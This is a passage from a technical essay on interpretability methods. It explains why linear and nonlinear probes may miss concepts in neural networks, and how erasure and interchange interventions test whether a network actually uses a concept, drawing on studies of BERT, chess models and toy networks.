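A model that adds numbers in an unexpected order could get the total right even if every probe for the left-to-right running sum failed. Those failures would show only that one kind of probe, fitted to one set of examples, did not predict the concept from the activations at one place. The claim that the network lacks the concept is much broader, because it covers every layer, position and form of encoding.

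A complicated enough probe can predict a concept from any layer that gives different inputs different activations. It is therefore more useful to call a concept absent if no reasonably simple probe, anywhere in the network, predicts it better than the same kind of probe does on an untrained copy. A low score could mean that the concept is absent in this sense, but it often has a more ordinary explanation.

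### A feature stored as a distance from zero

Suppose a network encodes a feature by how far the activation lies from zero along one direction, and the feature is present when the position *u* along that direction is between −1 and 1. Of four activations with *u* = −2, −½, ½ and 2, the middle two have the feature and the outer two don't.

A linear probe gives each activation the score wu + b. The scores of the middle two activations (u = ±½) add up to 2b, as do those of the outer two (u = ±2), so the probe can't score one pair above zero and the other below. (Linear probes failed to find the disc colours in OthelloGPT for the same reason, until researchers relabelled them "mine" and "yours".) The fitted probe makes the feature look completely absent, because the cross-entropy is lowest at w = 0 and b = 0, where every activation gets a probability of one half. A probe that also receives u²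 can separate the pairs, because 1 − u² is ¾ for the middle two and −3 for the outer two.

A 2026 puzzle for people learning technical AI safety contains a network that labels short texts with eight yes-or-no features, such as whether they mention a food or a country. It is more than 95% accurate on each. Linear probes on the 64 activations of its second layer had an AUROC of at least 0.995 for seven features but only 0.487 for country, no better than guessing. A probe with a hidden layer reached 0.987 for country, so the activations did contain information about country that the linear probe missed.

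To learn how the network encoded countries, the solver fitted a quadratic probe, which also receives the products of its inputs. Since 64 inputs have 2,080 such products, the solver first reduced the activations to the eight directions along which they varied most, which have only 36. This probe reached 0.973, and nearly all its success came from one direction, close to the one the linear probe used for food. A positive value on the food direction meant the text mentioned a food, and a value near zero, of either sign, meant it mentioned a country. The square of this value alone predicted country with an AUROC of 0.976. In the example above, ½ would be a text with both a food and a country, 2 a food only, −½ a country only, and −2 neither. The four combinations were about equally common, so the encoding did not depend on a correlation between the two features.

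In this example, the network's accurate output showed that the second layer contained the information about countries, because the later layers must have got it from there. Accurate output does not give the same evidence for an intermediate concept, so the test is to fit a nonlinear probe and compare it with the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

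Nonlinear encoding shouldn't be the default explanation for a low probe score. *PoolBench* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural-network probes on three language models. When a concept was hard for one kind of probe, the other kind also scored close to chance on it. *PoolBench* concludes that this rules out nonlinear encoding, which is slightly too strong because a different nonlinear probe might still succeed.

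### The wrong layer or the wrong token

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, probed a language model that reasons in writing before it answers a puzzle. Sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, their probe identified the answer 18% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Four tokens before, it was right 39% of the time, and one token before, 86%. Two tokens after the answer, accuracy fell back to 39%. Probing a single token could therefore have given an accuracy anywhere from 18% to 86%, depending on which token was chosen.

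How well a probe performs also depends on which layer it reads. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) probed language models for the demographic group that a text mentions, such as men or women. When only some of the texts mentioned a group, the last layer was never the best one to probe. The best layer beat it by 0.9 to 6 points of AUROC, and in five of eight cases the best layer was the first or second layer.

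The remedy is to probe every layer and several positions, choose the best combination of layer and position on one set of examples, and measure its score on another.

### A concept in terms the network doesn't use

In their study of AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues found that their probes were relatively poor at predicting Stockfish's threat score, which combines many kinds of threat into one number. They suggested that AlphaZero might value threats differently, or that it might spread the information over many activations, which their sparse probes penalised. Probes for two specific threats, one being whether the opponent can capture the queen, were much more accurate. McGrath and colleagues took this as a sign that the sparsity penalty was partly responsible. The result seems to fit the first explanation at least as well, because a network could detect every individual threat and still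 weigh them differently from Stockfish.

Two further tests could separate these explanations. Refitting the probe without the sparsity penalty would show how much the penalty reduced the probe's performance. Splitting the combined score into parts that a simple rule can label would show which parts the network represents. The same caution applies to holes. Scoring the probe under both conventions for diagonal pixels would show whether the network uses a different convention from the labelling rule.

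### Too few examples

A weak signal needs a large test set. For a balanced test set and a one-sided test, Hai and Li's rule for the number of test examples is

n ≥ (z₁ + z₂)² / (3(A − ½)²),

where *A* is the AUROC one hopes to detect, and *z₁* and *z₂* depend on the acceptable rates of false alarms and misses. With 5% false alarms and 20% misses, the numerator is about 6.2. Detecting an AUROC of 0.60 then takes about 210 test examples, 0.55 takes about 820, and 0.52 more than 5,000. These are minimum numbers, because the rule assumes the best possible probe and a real one must also learn from limited data. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, offer a method for a related problem, which is to estimate from a small pilot study how many more examples it would take to tell two probing set-ups apart.

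A low score can also result from averaging over very different inputs. In Hai and Li's model, if a share α of the examples carries a very clear signal and the rest carry none, the highest possible AUROC is ½ + α − α²/2. Suppose a network detects only large holes, and a tenth of the drawings have features large enough for it to classify. The AUROC would be at most about 0.6, even though the network classifies those drawings perfectly. Scoring large and small shapes separately would reveal the difference.

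A more flexible probe doesn't make up for a lack of data. Hai and Li compared probes in 72 settings with 300 examples each. The linear probe detected a signal in 69 of them, a small neural network in 53, and a kernel method, which can draw curved boundaries, in 46. So a nonlinear probe's failure on a few hundred examples adds little to the evidence from a linear probe. For a rule-defined concept, it is easy to generate more examples instead of switching probes.

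### A probe that never trained

Han and colleagues warn that "a probe that does not train is not a null". In one experiment, they tried to predict which answer option a model would mention next. Only two of the 12 probes for the first model lowered their loss even on their own training examples. For a second model, the final training loss was between 1.80 and 1.91, worse than the loss of about 1.79 from giving every option the same probability. The rules they had fixed in advance required every probe to train, so they reported no accuracies for either model. In an earlier experiment on the same puzzles, they had predicted the first model's next mention with 97% accuracy, using a different kind of probe and different positions.

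The training loss is therefore the first thing to check. A probe that fits its training examples but fails on new ones is more informative than one that fails on both. When Han and colleagues tried to predict the final answer before any reasoning, larger probes raised training accuracy from 30% to 96%, but accuracy on new puzzles stayed between 16% and 19%, around chance. Optimisation had clearly worked, but what the probes learned did not generalise. This is evidence against a signal at that position, or at least against one that these probes could learn from the examples they had.

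### Solving the task without the concept

Sometimes a null result is correct, and the network does well without the concept, like the graph transformers that judged connectivity by the number of edges at each node. Two challenges from 2023 show how researchers can establish this by working out what the network does instead. Stephen Casper trained two small networks on secret labelling rules and invited others to recover the rules. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges. Casper explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that he wanted a test that researchers could not have picked because their methods happened to work on it.

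The first network sorted handwritten digits into two classes, with 95.58% accuracy on test images. The only substantial hint was a picture of a handwritten 1. In a layer of 200 units, the solvers found 48 that responded to images resembling this 1 and 31 that responded to images resembling its negative. They measured similarity as Σx(c − ½), where *x* is the image, *c* is the hint and the sum runs over all pixels. A rule that put images with a middling score in one class and those with a high or low score in the other agreed with the network on 96.2% of images.

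Casper confirmed that they had found his rule, although he had written it in terms of distance. His labels depended on whether the total pixel difference between the image and the hint was medium, or else small or large. If every pixel of the hint is fully black or white, then

Σ|x − c| = Σc − 2Σx(c − ½),

so the distance and the similarity score carry the same information. The rule picks out a middle band along one direction, much like the country feature in the puzzle. A linear probe on the pixels would handle it badly, but the two groups of units turn it into something a linear probe can detect.

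The solvers checked their explanation by swapping activations. They replaced the activations of all 200 units at once, giving each unit its activation on another image that should have been equivalent if the explanation was correct. The network still gave the same label for 93% to 94% of images.

The second network was a one-layer transformer that labelled pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112. It was right on 98.6% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Casper's rule for a pair (x, y) builds up a score *z*, which starts at 0:

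- Add 3 if x² < 200√y.
- Subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.
- Round x^1.5 down, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5, and add the result.
- Add 5.5 if x + y < 133 and *z* is below −3.

The label is 1 if *z* ends at 0 or above.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not find this rule, and argued that the network had not learned it. They first replaced the attention weights, which normally vary with the input, with their averages. The network still labelled 92.7% of pairs correctly. With fixed attention, the activation at the last token is simply

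h = constant + a(x) + b(y),

where a(x) is a vector looked up for the first number and b(y) one looked up for the second. Only two directions in *h* mattered much. Along each of them, the activation is one number that depends on *x* plus another that depends on *y*. Answering 1 whenever both sums exceeded their thresholds matched 97.9% of the simplified network's answers and 91.5% of the full network's.

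Four lists of numbers, with an entry for each possible input, account for most of what the network does. Nothing in them corresponds to a running score that the network updates step by step. The solvers concluded that the network had memorised a compressed picture of the labels and filled in the gaps between training pairs, which would make the rule intractable to recover from the weights. When they swapped activations that their explanation treated as equivalent, the full network still classified about 94% of pairs correctly.

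Casper accepted this as a solution, though "just with an asterisk" because he had asked for the rule itself. He thought the solvers had made a strong case that finding the rule would be intractable, and he took the result as evidence against the view that neural networks, deep down, learn programs. He noted that they had not explained why the network's errors lay near the curved boundaries even though it had learned the repeating pattern in *x* so well. One possible reason is that the repeating pattern depends on *x* alone, so every pair containing a given *x* provides evidence about the pattern, whereas only pairs close to a curve show exactly where the curve lies.

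The claim that the network learned none of the rule goes a little beyond the evidence. Their account leaves a few percent of the labels unexplained, and they assumed without proof that the varying attention contributes only noise. But their account does make a running score very unlikely as the main mechanism, so a probe that failed to find *z* would be correct.

A probe for a single step might succeed anyway. Taking logarithms turns x² < 200√y into 2 log x − ½ log y < log 200, which compares the sum of a term in *x* and a term in *y* with a constant. A linear probe on *h* also computes a sum of this form, so it could perhaps approximate the condition even though the network never uses it.

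### Do human chess concepts fade with depth?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, drew a much bolder conclusion from falling probe scores. They studied an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Its input is a position written as text, followed by a token for a move. They probed four layers for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (knights protected by pawns deep in enemy territory). Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The probes' accuracy was as high as 85% in the early layers, but typically 50% to 65% by layer 15. They concluded that the deeper layers, which produce the strong play, drift away from human concepts towards "alien" ones.

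The fall appeared with all three kinds of probe, so it probably wasn't caused by one method. But two of the probes used only the activation of the move token. In the last layers, this activation has to encode the model's evaluation of the move, so other information may no longer be readable from it. The concepts could still be decodable from the activations of the other 78 tokens.

The high scores in the early layers are also open to question. Two of the six concepts are pawn advances on one side of the board. If the move being considered is such an advance, its token is nearly enough to predict the label, and an early layer may still represent little more than which move it is. The later fall in scores could then be partly due to losing that information. A probe on the move token before the first layer would test this, but Lomasov and colleagues report no such baseline, nor one for an untrained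 network.

The third probe used all 79 tokens and had a nonlinear step. It scored between 57% and 67% on ordinary chess, compared with 71% to 82% for logistic regression on the move token alone. It can reproduce any linear probe on that token by giving the other tokens zero weight and setting its offsets high enough that the nonlinear step has no effect. Its lower scores must therefore come from the fitting, whether because of limited data, the sparsity penalty or poor optimisation, so they are weak evidence about how the activations encode the concepts.

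The labels were few, and no rule defined them. The ordinary positions came from a published test suite. For Chess960, a variant in which the back-row pieces start in a random order, experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. With five-fold cross-validation on these alone, each probe had 32 positive examples to fit 1,024 weights. An accuracy of 70% on 80 balanced test positions has a standard error of about five percentage points. Real positions can also show several of the concepts at once, so some negative examples may have been mislabelled.

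Lomasov and colleagues also report that accuracy drops by 10% to 20% when they fit probes on ordinary chess and test them on Chess960. They attribute the drop to memorised patterns. In their table, the drop ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and averages 7.6. Some drop is to be expected whenever a probe is tested on unfamiliar positions, even if the network has memorised nothing.

Larger studies with rule-defined labels don't show a general decline in probe accuracy with depth. McGrath and colleagues had at least 50,363 training positions for every yes-or-no concept, and many concepts became easier to predict deeper in AlphaZero, a very strong player. Stockfish's evaluation of material was an exception that fits the idea of drift, since it became harder to predict in AlphaZero's later layers. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) probed Maia-2, a network that predicts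 the moves of human players at a given rating. Across 172 rule-defined concepts, average accuracy was 96.0% after the first of its two transformer blocks and 95.9% after the second. This is a weaker comparison, because Maia-2 is shallow and learns to imitate people.

The fall at the move token looks real, but the experiment can't show whether the network drifted to alien concepts or just lost information that was no longer needed for the output. It also can't show that networks become less human-like as they become stronger, because it compares layers of one finished network rather than networks of different strengths. A short program could label knight outposts in 100,000 positions, and probes on every token could then test the simpler explanations.

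### When a null result is strong

A null result is informative only if the same probe can find something comparable that is known to be there. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, learned this from an experiment on a 31-billion-parameter language model. The model read a description of a graph and chose between two actions, each leading to a different branch. The target was the second state on the branch it did not choose, which a program could work out exactly. The probe had to pick this state from six candidates in both graphs of a related pair. It succeeded in 2.0% of pairs, compared with 2.8% expected from guessing and 19.5% for a simple classifier that used the text and the model's choice.

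The same probe could not reliably identify even states whose labels were printed in the prompt, so its failure was not a clear null, although the model was good at the task and the test had 293 pairs. The probe represented each candidate by a fixed vector for its name, which worked poorly for finding the candidate in the activations. With vectors taken from the places where the model read the names, accuracy rose to about 96% on one printed label and to as much as 82% on the original target in individual graphs. This success was also ambiguous, because each graph had only two states at the second step, so a probe could identify the chosen one and infer the other by elimination.

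Sion then built pairs of graphs in which two possible continuations of the unchosen branch swapped roles while the chosen branch stayed the same. This time the probe first had to pass a positive control: identifying a state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates at least 80% of the time. It scored 40%, so Sion classed the first result as inconclusive. With more graphs and a better layer, it scored 88.6%. On a closer control, finding the continuation of the chosen branch, it scored 75.6%. On the unchosen branch, it scored 52.1% (95% interval 48.0% to 55.7%), where chance was 50%.

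This null result is much more credible than the first, but it is narrow. Accuracy was 70.3% when the lines that differed between the two graphs came early enough in the prompt for the candidates' vectors to reflect them. A further test on about 600 new groups of graphs would have had only a 35% chance of detecting a two-point advantage, so Sion did not run it.

Researchers can measure a probe's sensitivity by planting a signal in the network's activations. Han and colleagues added a vector for the correct answer at several strengths and refitted the probe each time. The probe identified the answer 97.5% of the time at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth and 24.9% at a thirtieth. Without the planted signal it scored 22.1%, and guessing would give 18.6%. Any natural signal was therefore weaker than a thirtieth of the planted one, if the network encodes the answer in a similar way. This bound might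 not hold if the network uses a different direction or a nonlinear code, so several types of probe should fail before anyone draws a strong conclusion.

A network's behaviour provides a separate check, but it is weak evidence by itself. When Jiao and colleagues set Maia-2 to imitate weak players, it blundered in positions where it found the best move at higher rating settings. Probes for the chess concepts were almost equally accurate at every rating. Retraining only the final linear layer raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8% on new positions, so the earlier layers had kept most of the information needed to find those moves.

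The evidence that a network does not represent a concept is strongest when the probes fail on the same inputs that the network gets wrong. For example, the graph transformers that relied on node degree gave wrong answers on pairs of ten-node chains. Suppose linear and nonlinear probes at every layer detected pairs of nodes one or two steps apart in those graphs, but for pairs five or more steps apart did no better than probes on an untrained copy of the network. The success on nearby pairs would show that the probes worked, and the network's wrong answers would make it unlikely that it encoded the longer connections in a form the probes missed. The best explanation would then be that the network does not compute those connections.

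## Testing whether the network uses the concept

A probe can detect a concept that the network doesn't need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both sentences are in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large sample of the original pairs, where tense varies. They then probed both versions for the tense of new sentences. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject was singular or plural, and again for the object.

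The probe had the following accuracy, in percent, on a network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages the results. Guessing would give 50%.

| Concept | Varied in training | Constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. With random initial vectors, accuracy for tense was only about 63%, but it was again almost the same in both versions.

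Ravichander and colleagues ran a further test on strings of letters, where a rule defined both the task and the concept. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. In half of the strings, they inserted a *c* at a random later position. The *c* carried no information about the answer, but a probe still detected it well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units did the task equally well but made the *c* harder to detect, so spare capacity is probably part of the reason the probe could find it.

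### A wrong answer can hide an informative score

Even when a probe finds the right answer in the activations for inputs that the network gets wrong, the output layer may still use the concept. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give an example in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. The correct answer *Z* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the final activation equals *Z*, and the network gives answers 0 and 1 the scores 0 and *Z* − 2. The network therefore always answers 0, which is wrong when *Z* = 1, although its score for answer 1 depends on *Z*.

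The scores are (0, −2) when *Z* is 0 and (0, −1) when *Z* is 1, so the network always answers 0. When the network is wrong, a probe on the activation gives the right answer, but a probe on the scores would too, because the second score determines *Z*. The output layer responds to the concept, but not strongly enough to change the answer.

Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore compared probes on the final activation with probes on the scores. They gave the language model Pythia-1.4B a list of six names, each with a task, and asked for the task of one of them. On 193 prompts that the fully trained model got wrong, the probe on the activation was right 14.0% of the time and the probe on the scores 18.1%. This gives no sign that the output layer discarded information, but the evidence is weak because guessing among the six tasks would be right 17% of the time and the probes had only 20 training examples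 per task.

Intervening on *Z* in the counterexample network would change the second score but leave the answer at 0, so researchers who recorded only the answer would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use *Z*.

### Predicting activations from concepts

Probe accuracy also can't show which of two concepts influences an activation more. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) probed wav2vec2, a network that processes speech. The probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The tasks differ, so these scores don't show that the speaker's identity shapes the activations more than the sounds do.

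Shen and colleagues propose an encoding probe, which works in the opposite direction and predicts the activation from a list of concepts by linear regression. Its error is the share of the variance it leaves unexplained,

UV = Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²,

where *ĥ* is the predicted activation and *h̄* is the average one. To measure the contribution of one concept, drop it from the list, refit the regression, and see how much UV rises. For drawings, the list might contain the number of holes, the number of pieces, the amount of ink and the perimeter. If dropping the number of holes didn't raise UV, an ordinary probe that seemed to detect holes might be relying on the other measurements. In their own experiments, Shen and colleagues found that grammar and word identity contributed independently to the activations.

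A concept can be important even if its contribution is small. Suppose a layer has 500 independent numbers with equal variance, and one of them is the number of holes. Dropping holes from the list would raise UV by only 0.002, even if the network's output depended on that number alone. The regression can also miss combinations of concepts. In OthelloGPT, for example, a disc's colour and the player to move would explain little separately, because the network represents "mine" and "yours". Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is observational, so it can't show what role a concept plays in the computation.

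### Erasing a concept

Interventions test use more directly. One kind removes the concept. Fit a linear probe, rescale its weights to a vector *w* of length one, and replace each activation with

h′ = h − (w·h)w.

The subtracted term is the part of *h* that lies along *w*. Since w·w = 1, the new activation has w·h′ = 0 for every input, so the probe gives the same output for all of them. Other directions may still encode the concept, so the procedure fits a new probe to *h′*, removes its direction too, and repeats until a new probe does no better than always predicting the most common label. The later layers then run on the final activation.

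Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this to the activations from which BERT predicts words. They measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, and compared this with its accuracy when they removed the same number of random directions instead. The table gives the accuracies, in percent, for four of their six properties. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

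| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after erasure | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Probes detected the start of a phrase fairly well, but erasing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Erasing parts of speech did far more damage than removing the same number of random directions. The result for grammatical roles is hard to interpret because erasing them removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations, and removing any 738 directions would leave only 30 dimensions.

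These figures come from sentences in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for erasing random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when the word is hidden.

A drop in performance after erasure can also be misleading, because the probe's direction may include other features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the concept's own features predict the concept perfectly. They studied probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if trained long enough on separable data.

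For example, suppose each activation consists of two numbers (p, m). The sign of *p* gives the concept, and the network's output depends only on the sign of *m*. Two examples with the concept are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two without it are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only *p* classifies all four correctly with a margin of 1. But the direction w = (1, 1)/√2 puts every example √2 from the boundary, so the fitted probe gives *m* as much weight as *p*.

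Erasing *w* moves (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0). This removes *m* for these two inputs, so the network does no better than chance on them, although it never used the concept. The other two activations become (2, −2) and (−2, 2), where the sign of *p* still gives the concept. The erasure has therefore damaged *m* without removing the concept. Kumar and colleagues show that repeating the procedure can eventually destroy all the information in the activations. They argue that amnesic probing is therefore flawed, because it treats a drop in performance as evidence that the network uses the concept.

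Elazar and colleagues tried to check whether erasing a property also removed other information. After erasing the property, they gave the model the correct label for it and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical roles, so erasing the roles must have removed other information.

Fitting the probe to matched examples can prevent this problem, and matching is easier when a rule defines the concept. In the example above, adding an example at (1, −1) with the concept and one at (−1, 1) without it makes *p* alone the best direction, so erasing that direction leaves *m* intact.

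### Setting a concept to another value

Instead of removing the concept, researchers can set it to a chosen value *t*:

h′ = h + (t − w·h)w.

This sets w·h′ to *t* and leaves the part of h perpendicular to *w* unchanged. A natural choice for *t* is the average of w·h over inputs with the other label. Like the edits to Othello boards and mazes, this is a stricter test than erasure when the rule predicts a specific new output.

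Ravulapalli and Chadha used a similar edit on the prompts with six names and tasks. When the model answered wrongly, they added a vector half as long as the activation, pointing from the model's answer towards the correct one. In the fully trained model, this fixed 241 of 271 errors, while a random vector of the same length fixed 21.

The later layers evidently respond to this direction, but that doesn't show that the unedited model uses it. At a much earlier point in training, the same kind of edit fixed 239 of 298 errors, although the unedited model answered only 26% of the prompts correctly. The later layers could already turn the direction into the right answer, but the model seldom produced that direction without the edit.

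### An interchange test on two graphs

An interchange intervention avoids having to choose *t*, because it copies a value that the network produced on another input. The input being edited is called the base, and the other is the source:

h′ = h_base + (w·h_source − w·h_base)w.

Suppose a network receives a graph with six nodes and two letters. It should output the first letter if a path connects nodes 1 and 4, and the second letter otherwise. The hypothesis is that the network works out whether these two nodes are connected and uses the result to choose a letter.

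| | Edges | Letters | Are 1 and 4 connected? | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6, 6–1 | P, Q | Yes | P |
| Source | 1–2, 2–3, 3–1, 4–5, 5–6, 6–4 | R, S | No | S |

The base graph is a ring and the source graph is two separate triangles. Every node in both graphs has two edges, so the network can't distinguish the graphs by degree. Neither graph has an edge between nodes 1 and 4.

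The experimenter runs the network on both inputs and records w·h. If it is 1.8 for the ring and −2.1 for the triangles, the experimenter subtracts 3.9*w* from the ring's activation and runs the later layers on the result. The rule predicts the output Q, because the value for connectedness now comes from the triangles while the letters still come from the ring input. If the output is still P, the edit was too weak to change it. An output of S would suggest that the edit copied the letters too, and any other output would suggest that the edit caused damage.

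Even if the output is Q, *w* might only encode whether the graph contains a triangle. A source with the triangles 1–2–4 and 3–5–6 can test this, because nodes 1 and 4 are connected in it. Copying *w*'s value from this source into the ring should leave the output at P if *w* encodes whether the two nodes are connected, but change it to Q if *w* only detects triangles.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs in which the output matches the rule's prediction. If the concept is balanced and the pairs are random, the base and source have the same value in half of the pairs, so an edit with no effect would score 50%. It is therefore better to report accuracy separately for the pairs where the output should change.

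Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, place such tests in a general theory. Let N_i be the state of the network after an intervention *i*, and let A_j be the state of an algorithm after the corresponding intervention *j*. If τ translates network states into values of the algorithm's variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network when

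τ(N_i) = A_j

for every permitted intervention. In the graph example, *i* is the change along *w* and *j* replaces "connected" with "not connected" in the rule.

A concept may occupy several directions, so the general form of the interchange uses an invertible map φ. The map converts the activation into new coordinates, some of which should hold the concept:

h′ = φ⁻¹((I − D)φ(h_base) + Dφ(h_source)).

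Here *D* is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to be copied and zeros elsewhere. A method called distributed alignment search fits φ so that the network's outputs after each swap match the algorithm's outputs, while the network's weights stay fixed.

Geiger and colleagues describe a network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs whether both pairs match or both differ. One algorithm for this task judges whether each pair matches, then compares the two judgments. Researchers could not find separate groups of units for the two judgments, but after rotating the activations, they found coordinates that behaved as expected if the network used this algorithm.

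### Activations that no input produces

An interchange copies values that the network produced, but the network may not have produced them in that combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all the activations for one class lie within a distance *r* of the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin and so outside the circle. They also found that three common kinds of intervention moved real activations away from their natural distribution.

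This is often harmless. For example, if the next layer has weight matrix *W* and the edit adds a vector *v* with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output doesn't change. The more serious risk is that the edited activation triggers a pathway that natural inputs never use. That pathway could still produce the predicted output, so high interchange accuracy doesn't rule it out.

Grant and colleagues reduce the risk by adding a penalty that keeps edited activations close to natural ones. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the interventions. For a rule-defined concept, researchers can also compare the edit directly with a real input. In the graph example, they can generate an input with the two triangles and the letters P and Q, and check whether the later layers process the edited ring similarly.

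### When the mapping does the work

Distributed alignment search fits φ to produce the predicted outputs, so a flexible φ raises the same concern as a powerful probe. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025) proved that if φ can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm for a task can be matched to almost any network that solves it. They assume that the set of possible inputs is countable, that every layer gives different inputs different activations, that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it, and that the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm.

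Like the perfect probe described earlier, φ can identify the input from the activation. It can then compute the concept itself and store it in one coordinate and everything else in the others. A swap then usually creates a combination of coordinates that no real input has. Nothing determines where φ⁻¹ sends this combination, so φ⁻¹ can map it to an activation that gives the predicted output. The mapping then carries out the algorithm, and the network might work completely differently.

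Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model must name the recipient. With nonlinear maps, interchange accuracy reached 100% even on randomly initialised models, which can't do the task. Interchange scores therefore need an untrained baseline as much as probe scores do.

One response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, while a large nonlinear map was almost perfect throughout. This suggests that the linear maps were detecting something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also can't isolate a concept that the network stores nonlinearly, such as the distance from zero in the earlier example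 of countries.

Another response is to require the map to generalise. Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, the theorem shows that these networks implement all of the algorithms. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network does on new inputs. They add that the nonlinear maps proved too hard to learn, but in the experiment they discuss, this was true for only one of the three algorithms, and the maps for the other two were nearly perfect.

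Ordinary held-out examples are too weak a test of generalisation. The nonlinear maps passed that test but failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the data used to fit φ. For connectedness, the equivalent would be to test on graphs from a new generator.

### Linear maps can also mislead

A linear map can connect two directions that are unrelated in the network's own computation. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting false concepts parasite features. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (*d*, *s*). The first, *d*, is 1 if two nodes are connected and −1 if they are not, but no later layer uses it. The network answers "yes" if *s* is above 0 and "no" otherwise, and *s* happens to be −½ for both test inputs.

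Copying the value along *w* = (1, 1)/√2 from the connected source (1, −½) to the unconnected base (−1, −½) adds √2*w* = (1, 1) to the base, because the two values of *w*·*h* differ by √2. The result is (0, ½), and the answer changes to "yes". The edit turns a difference in *d* into a change in *s*, which makes the network appear to use connectedness.

To show that this happens in real models, Sutter and colleagues tested an absurd rule, in which "the man" takes a singular verb and "the woman" a plural one. Interventions using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations strongly shifted Pythia-1B's choice of verb toward the one the rule requires, although computing the rule would not help a model produce grammatical English.

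The carried one in two-digit addition, which Llama-3.1-8B does with 99.1% accuracy, was a more plausible case. Using a fitted map, the researchers could raise or lower the tens digit of the model's answer as the rule for carrying predicts. But the model hardly depended on the two directions that the map used, since erasing them left accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% after erasing random pairs of directions.

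Erasure is therefore a useful check after a successful interchange. A second check is to see where unedited inputs lie. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map for ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, respectively. For the two false concepts, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output.

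Researchers disagree about when such an effect is an illusion. Makelov and colleagues argued that an intervention is unfaithful if it relies on a direction that doesn't affect the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can partly overlap with such directions. Sutter and colleagues instead ask whether the two directions operate independently in the network. This seems the better question, though they admit that independence is hard to define.

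### A null effect and a spare copy

The small drop after erasing the directions for carrying is strong evidence that the network doesn't rely on them, but not proof, because language models can partly compensate for removed components. A network may also store the same concept in more than one place. Suppose two tokens each store connectedness as 1 or 0, and a later layer takes the larger value. Erasing the concept at one token has no effect because the other still supplies it, so the test detects the network's dependence on the concept only if both are erased.

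To support a claim that a network doesn't use a concept, experimenters should erase the concept at every layer and token where probes can read it, both separately and together. They should refit the probes after each erasure, since later layers may recover the concept from elsewhere. Erasing more raises the risk of damaging something else, so the comparison with erasing random directions becomes more important.

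### Networks with a known mechanism

To find out how often these methods give the right answer, researchers need networks whose mechanism they already know. Sutter and colleagues describe a simple negative case, in which a copy of a language model has one extra unit that records the gender of the subject but has no outgoing connections. A probe can read gender perfectly from this unit, but the unit can't affect the model's output. The hand-built network that colours the outside of a curve is a positive case, because its output depends on the colouring state by design.

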